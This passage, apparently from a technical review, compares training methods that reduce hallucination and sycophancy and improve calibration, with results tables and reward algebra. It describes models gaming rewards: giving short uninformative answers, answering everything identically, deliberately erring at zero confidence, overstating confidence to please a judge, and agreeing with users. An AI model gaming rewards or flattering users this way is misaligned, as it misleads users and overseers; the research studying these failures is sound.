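| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Choosing the most precise answers for SFT did make the model less detailed. But when the reward was for precision alone, the model stated more true facts than before and still lost most comparisons, because some of those facts had little to do with the question. Rewarding detail made this worse. The relevance term fixed it and lowered precision by less than two points. The team's main model uses no detail term.

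The 54.4% win rate calls for some caution because the relevance term trains the model to win comparisons with the starting model, which is almost what the evaluation measures. Training and evaluation used different models as judges, which makes it less likely that the trained model merely learned one judge's quirks. The prompts were all factual questions, so the result doesn't show how the model would do at creative writing or casual conversation. The win rate also varied by question set, from 65.2% on one to 47.1% on the hardest.

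### A reward for making no errors

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a simpler reward and tested it on ordinary chat benchmarks. A verifier compares the whole answer with web documents and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any. An answer with one error in 20 claims therefore gets the same reward as one with 20 errors, and padding an answer with safe, irrelevant facts doesn't raise the reward.

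They compared this reward with others on Qwen3-8B, a model that had already finished its post-training:

| Further training | Wrong claims in long answers | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7% | 18.7% |
| DPO on fact-checked pairs | 53.4% | 53.0% | 18.3% |
| Reward: a judge's rating of quality | 65.4% | 55.0% | 18.0% |
| Reward: share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.2% | 14.9% |
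| Reward: no contradictions | 37.5% | 53.9% | 17.9% |

The all-or-nothing reward reduced errors the most, and its losses in win rate were small enough to be due to chance. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so the claims the model dropped were mostly errors.

The judge's rating instead raised the share of wrong claims by 3.5 points and hardly changed either win rate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

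The all-or-nothing reward still depends on the drift penalty. In one test with β at 0.001, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers, which rarely contradict anything, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The team also stopped training if any benchmark of general ability fell by more than 10%, which helps explain why the final model lost so little. The model trained on the share of supported claims lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score, well past that limit, so the comparison between the two models may be uneven.

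### Rewarding "I don't know"

An answer of "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always earns the full reward of 1. An attempt with a chance p of being right earns only p on average. Declining every question would therefore maximize the reward, but the drift penalty keeps the model answering.

In practice, Qwen3-8B did not go that far. On PopQA's obscure questions, its wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% and its abstentions rose from about 8% to 55%, while its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, which has difficult science questions, wrong answers fell from 50% to 28% and right answers from about 49% to 44%. When the prompt required an answer, the model was as accurate as before on both tests, which suggests that it had not lost knowledge.

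*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave abstention a lower value. It uses the same scoring as AA-Omniscience (1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention), so answering and abstaining again earn the same expected reward when the model has a 50% chance of being right. If an abstention earned *a* instead of 0, this break-even point would be (1 + *a*)/2, which is 75% for *a* = 0.5 and 25% for *a* = −0.5.

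The model behaved roughly as this predicts. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abstained on 33.7% of questions with a = 0.5, 24.0% with a = 0 and 15.4% with a = −0.5. These are its results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to help:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| SFT on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
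| Reward of 1 if right, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Rewarding only correct answers gave the highest accuracy but almost eliminated abstention. TruthRL was 3.7 points less accurate than that but made half as many errors. Without retrieved documents, it cut Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, averaged over four datasets, while correct answers fell by about one point. A Qwen model's correct answers fell more, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

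The clearest case of overshooting came from R-Tuning, a different method that uses SFT to teach the model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts. Before either kind of training, Llama solved 83.0% of GSM8K's grade-school math problems. After R-Tuning, it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. After TruthRL, it solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%. One likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning also penalized abstention relative to the other sampled answers whenever one of them was right.

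TruthRL did not measure chat win rates, so the Qwen3-8B experiment is better evidence that a model can learn to abstain without losing win rate. Neither study's main tests measured sycophancy. A model that recognizes the limits of its knowledge might resist a user's wrong suggestion, or it might accept the suggestion because it has no answer of its own.

### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

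In an early attempt to reduce sycophancy, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*) turned labeled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They created conversations in which an imaginary linguistics professor agreed or disagreed with the claim, but the correct reply depended only on whether the claim was true.

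The researchers removed every claim that the model misclassified when no opinion was present. If the model can't tell whether a claim is true, the correct replies are effectively random to it, so it can't learn that they don't depend on the professor's view. The researchers then used SFT to train four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM on a mix of five parts of this data to one part ordinary instruction data.

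Agreement with users on Perez's opinion questions fell by between 4.7% and 10.0%. The larger models also stopped agreeing with absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, when a user claiming to be a mathematics professor endorsed them. The smallest, 8-billion-parameter model came to agree with every false sum, probably because it could not judge the training claims well enough to learn the rule.

All the sums in the test were false, so a model that learned to disagree with everyone would have scored perfectly. The training data included users who were right, which should discourage blanket disagreement, but the researchers did not test agreement with true sums because their smaller models could not reliably recognize them. Scores on the MMLU knowledge exam did not fall, but the researchers did not report chat win rates.

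Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, report that agreement fell on opinion questions about language research, the subject closest to the training data, but the improvement did not carry over to politics or philosophy.

### Penalizing agreement in the reward

Papadatos and Freedman changed the reward instead. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to recognize sycophantic answers. They then subtracted its score S from the ordinary reward R:

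corrected reward = R − λS.

They chose λ so that, across different answers to the same prompt, the sycophancy penalty λS typically varied 75% as much as the ordinary reward R. An answer one standard deviation more sycophantic than usual therefore had to score 0.75 standard deviations higher on the ordinary reward to offset the added penalty.

They tested this on feedback about 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. They used each reward to select the best of N answers, with N up to 32. As N grew, the selected feedback depended more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward and less under the corrected one. But they did not train a language model on the corrected reward, measure win rates or check whether the selected answers still agreed with users who were right.

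A penalty that is too large could suppress good answers, so it helps to know the smallest one that works. Shapira and colleagues, whose covariance formula gives the condition for training to increase agreement, derived it as well. As before, let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(r/β) among the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. On a prompt where the user is wrong, the smallest sufficient penalty on agreeing answers is

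λ* = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀)).

When the penalty λ* is above zero, subtracting it from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by e^(−λ*/β), which equals m₀/m₁. This makes the two averages equal, so training doesn't change the rate of agreement. The proof also shows that no other model that meets this limit is closer, in KL divergence, to the model ordinary RLHF would produce. Because the penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, it doesn't change how the reward ranks those answers against each other.

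The required penalty depends on β as well as on the rewards. In the earlier example, every correction scores 1, 90% of agreeing answers score 0, and the other 10%, which are persuasive, score 4. With β = 4, agreement falls even without a penalty, so λ* is 0. With β = 1, agreement would rise from 30% to 50% without a penalty, and λ* is about 0.85, which keeps it at 30%.

Shapira and colleagues did not test this correction in training, and using it would require a reliable way to detect agreement. Agreement can be subtle, as when an answer omits facts that count against the user's view, and a model might learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty also has to apply only when the user is wrong. Suppose the model would normally endorse a true belief 90% of the time, but the software labels that belief false. With β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.5 divides the odds of agreeing by e⁵, or about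 148, so the model agrees with the correct user only 6% of the time.

Even a perfect detector would leave existing sycophancy in place, because the correction only prevents an increase. Many models already give in to users before preference training, so a developer who wanted to reduce this below its starting level would need a larger penalty.

### When resistance becomes stubbornness

A model can do well on a sycophancy test by rarely changing its answers. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested for this by adding a suggested answer to factual multiple-choice questions and attributing it either to the user or to a reliable source, such as an expert or a textbook. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested answer was right.

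Claude Opus 5 adopted suggested answers less often than Claude Sonnet 5, whether they came from the user (21% vs. 78%) or a reliable source (27% vs. 98%). The user figures alone would make Opus 5 look far less sycophantic. These averages mix good and bad suggestions, so some of Opus 5's refusals were correct, but it also changed its answer less often than Sonnet 5 when the source was right.

Attempts to reduce sycophancy also tended to make models less likely to adopt a reliable source's answers. The team used prompts that warned only about deferring to the user and, on open models, also adjusted the activations. The more a remedy reduced adoption of the user's answers, the more it tended to reduce adoption of the reliable source's answers (correlations of 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones). Removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also made open models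 less responsive to reliable corrections.

The researchers conclude that much factual sycophancy comes more from giving an unsupported claim too much weight than from seeking approval. In line with this, the user's false belief had about the same effect when the model was told that only a private grader would see its answer. They did not test preference training, but an agreement penalty could plausibly have the same side effect if it acts on the same mechanism.

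The side effect may be avoidable. *SWAY* (2026) reports that prompting models to reason through counterfactuals nearly eliminated measured sycophancy in most cases and left them responsive to new evidence, whereas a plain instruction not to be sycophantic sometimes made them more so. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tests SMART, a training method, on 1,000 questions that the models had first answered wrongly. The user then tentatively suggested the right answer. With SMART, the Mistral model accepted 64.8% of these corrections and the Qwen model 79.6%, more than with any other method tested. Llama 2 accepted 72.1%, slightly below the 75.2% it reached when prompted to reason step by step, but that prompt did little to stop it from accepting wrong suggestions.

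## What would a single training objective have to contain?

Most of the remedies tested so far fix only one property each. A developer who wants all of these properties has to combine several rewards without letting one undo another, and some of the requirements for doing so follow from simple algebra.

### A charge for wrong answers

Guessing is the best strategy on any test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why models still bluff after training meant to stop it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade chat answers on a ten-point scale, and its rubric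 may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a false claim.

The remedy is to subtract a penalty L for each error. An answer with probability p of being right then earns

p − (1 − p)L

on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). To make t the break-even confidence, set L = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip.) AA-Omniscience and TruthRL both use a penalty of 1.

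Even a tiny penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but with a penalty of L per wrong answer the scores are 24 − 75L and 22 − 26L, so GPT-5-thinking-mini leads once L passes about 0.04, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 4%. At L = 1 both scores are negative, so a model that declined every question would score higher than either.

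The right penalty for an error depends on the harm it would do. A wrong expansion of an acronym matters less than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes stating the penalty in the prompt, so that a model can answer more freely when errors would do little harm. The proposal is for evaluations, but a developer could also vary the stated penalty during training.

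### A reward for accurate confidence

A threshold only tells a model whether to answer. To train it to state how sure it is, the objective needs a proper scoring rule, and the proof that the Brier score is one takes two lines. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on q, and it is lowest at q = p.

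Some penalties that look just as sensible fail this test. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests an absolute-error penalty, which is 1 − q for a right answer and q for a wrong one. Its expected value is p + (1 − 2p)q, which is linear in q, so a model with a 60% chance of being right minimizes its expected penalty by stating 100% confidence.

The confidence term also must not encourage deliberate errors, since a wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that its RLCR reward, which gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty, avoids this. If the model's stated confidence equals the probability p that its answer is right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

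Their proof does not extend to the logarithmic score. If that score replaces the Brier penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence receives 0. The deliberately wrong answer receives the higher reward whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

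The Brier penalty must also weigh no more than the correctness term. If it counts twice as much, the expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, and deliberate errors become worthwhile again.

### A judge that cannot see the confidence statement

Adding a Brier term to an ordinary preference reward does not produce calibrated confidence if the judge likes confident answers. As an illustration, suppose the judge adds a·q to the reward for stated confidence q, whether or not the answer is right. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the part of the reward that involves confidence is

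a·q − λ(q − y)².

Its expected value is a·q − λ(q − p)² − λp(1 − p). The slope with respect to q is a − 2λ(q − p), which is zero at

q = p + a/(2λ).

With a = 0.2 and λ = 1, the model overstates its confidence by ten points. It states 70% for answers that are right 60% of the time, and 100% for answers that are right more than 90% of the time. This adds only 0.01 to its Brier penalty per question, which is why a mild bias in the judge can inflate stated confidence this much. Nobody has measured a in these units, but Leng, Fein and their colleagues found in their tests that real reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence.

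Raising λ would shrink the error. But λ can't exceed the weight on correctness, so the developer would have to raise both, and the judge's opinion of everything else would count for less. A simpler fix is to remove the confidence statement before the judge sees the answer, as PPO-C does. That works for a number at the end of an answer but not for a "probably" in the middle of a sentence, because deleting the word changes the claim.

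The confidence term can also interfere with the decision to answer. With an error penalty of 1, a model should answer when its chance of being right, p, is at least 50%. If the developer adds a Brier penalty to the same reward but applies it only to attempted answers, an attempt earns 2p − 1 − p(1 − p) on average, and the break-even point rises to about 62%.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reasons, answers and then states its confidence. The training method, DCPO, rewards the answer and the confidence statement separately and masks the gradients so that each reward trains only its own part of the text. The confidence target depends partly on the share of answers sampled for the same question that were right. If five out of eight were right, that share is 62.5%, which is a less noisy signal than a single right or wrong verdict.

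On five math benchmarks, Qwen3-8B trained this way was as accurate as with GRPO and 4.3% more accurate than with RLCR. Its ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128. Ma and colleagues did not measure chat win rates.

Ma and colleagues also prove that when a model is overconfident, the changes that raise accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. This result is compatible with the RLCR proof because the two rest on different assumptions. In the RLCR proof, the model can choose its answer and its confidence independently. In the proof by Ma and colleagues, the model can lower its confidence only by favoring less confident responses, which are wrong more often. Their proof also treats accuracy as a fixed target, although raising an overconfident model's accuracy itself narrows the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The conflict is therefore a good reason to separate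 the two rewards, but it does not show that accuracy and calibration must trade off.

### A truth signal that ignores the user's opinion

A proper scoring rule trains a model to state the probability that the grader will accept its answer, whether or not the grader is right. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, but a grader who has read the user's message has a 75% chance of accepting it when the user agrees with it. The model then scores best by stating 75% confidence to that user, so training would teach it to be more confident when the user agrees.

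The grader should see the question and the answer but not the user's opinion, and should give the same verdict whether the user was right, was wrong or gave no opinion. It also needs to see any evidence the user supplied, such as a document or a measurement. Otherwise training would discourage the model from updating on good information, as many remedies for sycophancy already do.

Math problems, code and trivia have answer keys, and web searches can check individual factual claims. Forecasts can be checked against what later happens, which neither users nor raters can sway. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of forecasting questions drawn from news, with rewards for accuracy and for the Brier score. The survey also reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained with proper scores matched the accuracy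 of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. But most requests for advice or explanation have no later outcome to check the answer against.

Another source is agreement among answers, provided that the reward is for more than agreeing. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check. The model writes a group of responses to one true-or-false question. Each response gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give it. An answer then earns

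log(actual share / predicted share),

plus a score for the accuracy of the prediction. Suppose six of eight responses answer "false", and every response predicted that 60% would. "False" earns log(0.75/0.60) ≈ 0.22, and "true" earns log(0.25/0.40) ≈ −0.47. The reward goes to answers that are more common than the group expected. The reasoning behind it is that those who hold a belief expect it to be more common than others do, so the group tends to underpredict what its members honestly think.

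In Mytsyk and colleagues' true-or-false test, the model reversed 23% of its answers under user pressure before training and 4% after. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, about as high as with GRPO trained on the correct answers. A related method that also gives larger rewards for rarer answers worked too, while two methods that don't had no effect. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that these larger rewards explain why the method works, but they call this a conjecture because they tried only four mechanisms on one dataset.

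This signal rewards honesty rather than truthfulness, because its target is the model's own belief. A model that believes a myth is rewarded for repeating it. The user's opinion can also affect the signal, because every response in the group comes from a prompt that includes that opinion. The proof therefore has to assume that the model's behavior splits into an honest part and a sycophantic part. In one variant of the reward, sycophancy fell to zero because the model gave the same answer to everything, with 50% accuracy. An objective that measured only resistance to the user would have given that model a perfect score.

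*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) instead uses peer prediction across models, scoring a model by how much its answer helps a second model predict other models' answers. Using several models should reduce the effect of one model's quirks, but not the effect of a misconception they all share.

### Weights or limits?

These requirements suggest an objective with two separate parts:

answer reward = B + w·T
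confidence reward = −(q − y)²

B is the judge's score for the answer with the confidence statement removed. T is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A check without access to the user's opinion decides which of these applies. The objective also includes the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. This objective is an untested sketch.

B needs a ceiling, or enough polish could make up for any error. With B between 0 and 1, a threshold of 50% and w above 1, no wrong answer can score higher than an abstention. Huang and colleagues proposed a similar limit for DPO, whose loss otherwise keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens.

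Even a bounded judge shifts the abstention threshold. Suppose w = 1 and the judge scores an attempt 0.5 higher than "I don't know". The attempt then earns 2p − 1 + 0.5 more than abstaining, so the objective rewards answering whenever the model has more than a 25% chance of being right, instead of the intended 50%. The developer has to raise w to compensate, without knowing exactly how large the judge's bias is.

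Constraints offer a way around guessing the weight. Safe RLHF, a method for balancing helpfulness and harmlessness, trains a reward model r and a separate cost model c. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets out the problem, the model should

maximize: average r − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with average c ≤ τ.

For truthfulness, c could be the share of wrong claims and τ the highest share the developer will accept. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard way to train this. The algorithm gives each limit a multiplier, which rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls, but never below zero, while the model stays within it. At any moment the model is maximizing a weighted sum, and training adjusts the weights based on the limits the developer chose.

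Shapira and colleagues, for example, derived a penalty on agreement from the constraint that a model become no more sycophantic than it was at the start. Their exact penalty differs for every prompt, so it would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. They therefore also propose a single penalty that holds agreement constant on average.

An overall limit on wrong answers can still allow a high error rate in one subject. If a fifth of the prompts are medical, a model could meet a 5% limit while getting 25% of the medical prompts wrong and making no errors elsewhere. A developer would need separate limits for the subjects where errors do the most harm.

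Calibration works poorly as a constraint because the expected Brier penalty includes p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the answer is right. That term depends on how uncertain the model is, not on how accurately it reports its uncertainty. On a question where the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, the penalty is 0.25 even with perfect calibration. To meet a limit of 0.1, the model would have to avoid such questions or answer them wrongly on purpose. Limits make more sense for false claims and for the effect of the user's opinion on the answer, while calibration stays a reward.

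Neither approach is easy to run. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) calls Safe RLHF more complex and less stable than standard RLHF, and warns that weighted sums can make training less stable when the objectives conflict.

A third option is to give less weight to preference pairs in which the preferred answer scores worse on a separate criterion, such as correctness, safety or length. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (Liu and Yan, 2026) does this with a modified version of DPO. The method sets the reduction from dataset statistics before training, then makes a further correction if the model still drifts. In four domains, it reduced drift on the separate criterion and kept most of what ordinary DPO learned from the preferences. It also balanced the two better than deleting the conflicting pairs or using recent constrained and multi-objective methods. It requires a score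 for every answer, so it depends on the same truth signal as the other options.

### Has any training run measured all four properties?

A non-exhaustive search of papers posted since 2025 found none that reports win rate, truthfulness, sycophancy and calibration for the same training run. The closest match is a 2024 paper by Leng and colleagues, which reports Arena-Hard win rates, TruthfulQA accuracy and the calibration of stated confidence for PPO and DPO experiments, but not sycophancy.

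Other runs cover fewer of the properties. Damani and colleagues list accuracy and three measures of confidence. Mytsyk and colleagues report sycophancy and accuracy. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for sycophancy and measured accuracy and ECE. This tests how sycophancy affects calibration, but not how much resisting sycophancy lowers win rate.

Tülu 3 offers a partial substitute, because separate teams tested the same two versions of it, one from before DPO and one from after. As its win rate rose, it gave up correct answers less often under pressure, but it shared users' opinions more often and made more confident factual errors. None of these results is a truthfulness score. Because the teams used different questions, the results also can't show whether the model became overconfident on the questions where it defers to users.

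Measuring calibration would take little extra work on many tests. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most current benchmarks already provide what is needed to calculate a calibration score, and they want leaderboards to add a calibration column.

### Is a lower win rate the price of honest hedging?

One argument says that some loss is unavoidable, even with perfect judges. Suppose two models give the same answer, which has a 60% chance of being right. One states it plainly, which amounts to 100% confidence, and the other says it is 60% sure. A judge who knows the truth gives each the Brier penalty it deserves:

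| | Plain answer | Hedged answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is right (60% of the time) | 0 | 0.16 | Plain |
| The answer is wrong (40% of the time) | 1 | 0.36 | Hedged |
| Average penalty | 0.40 | 0.24 | |

The hedged answer scores better on average, but the plain one wins 60% of the comparisons, even though this judge has no bias against hedging. A win rate counts how often an answer is better and not by how much, so it favors overstatement whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong.

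The opposing argument is that better judging would remove the loss, and an experiment by Kalai and colleagues supports it for factual questions. They gave four models that were at the frontier in early 2026 a simple check against errors. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The researchers scored the models by accuracy alone and also with an error penalty of 1 that the prompt announced:

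| Model | Accuracy, without → with the check | Score with a stated penalty, without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With the check, every model was less accurate but scored higher once errors were penalized. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to decline every question.

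Better judges would therefore help only if they also reported how much better one answer is than another. They would also need to know how much an error would harm the user, but Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. And a judge can't tell from one answer whether "60% sure" was well calibrated, because checking calibration takes many answers.

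Training a model to be more honest may lower its win rate only slightly on ordinary chat prompts, since Chen, Asai and colleagues sharply reduced Qwen3-8B's false claims with almost no loss of win rate. The loss is probably larger on difficult factual questions, where an honest model has to hedge or abstain much more often.
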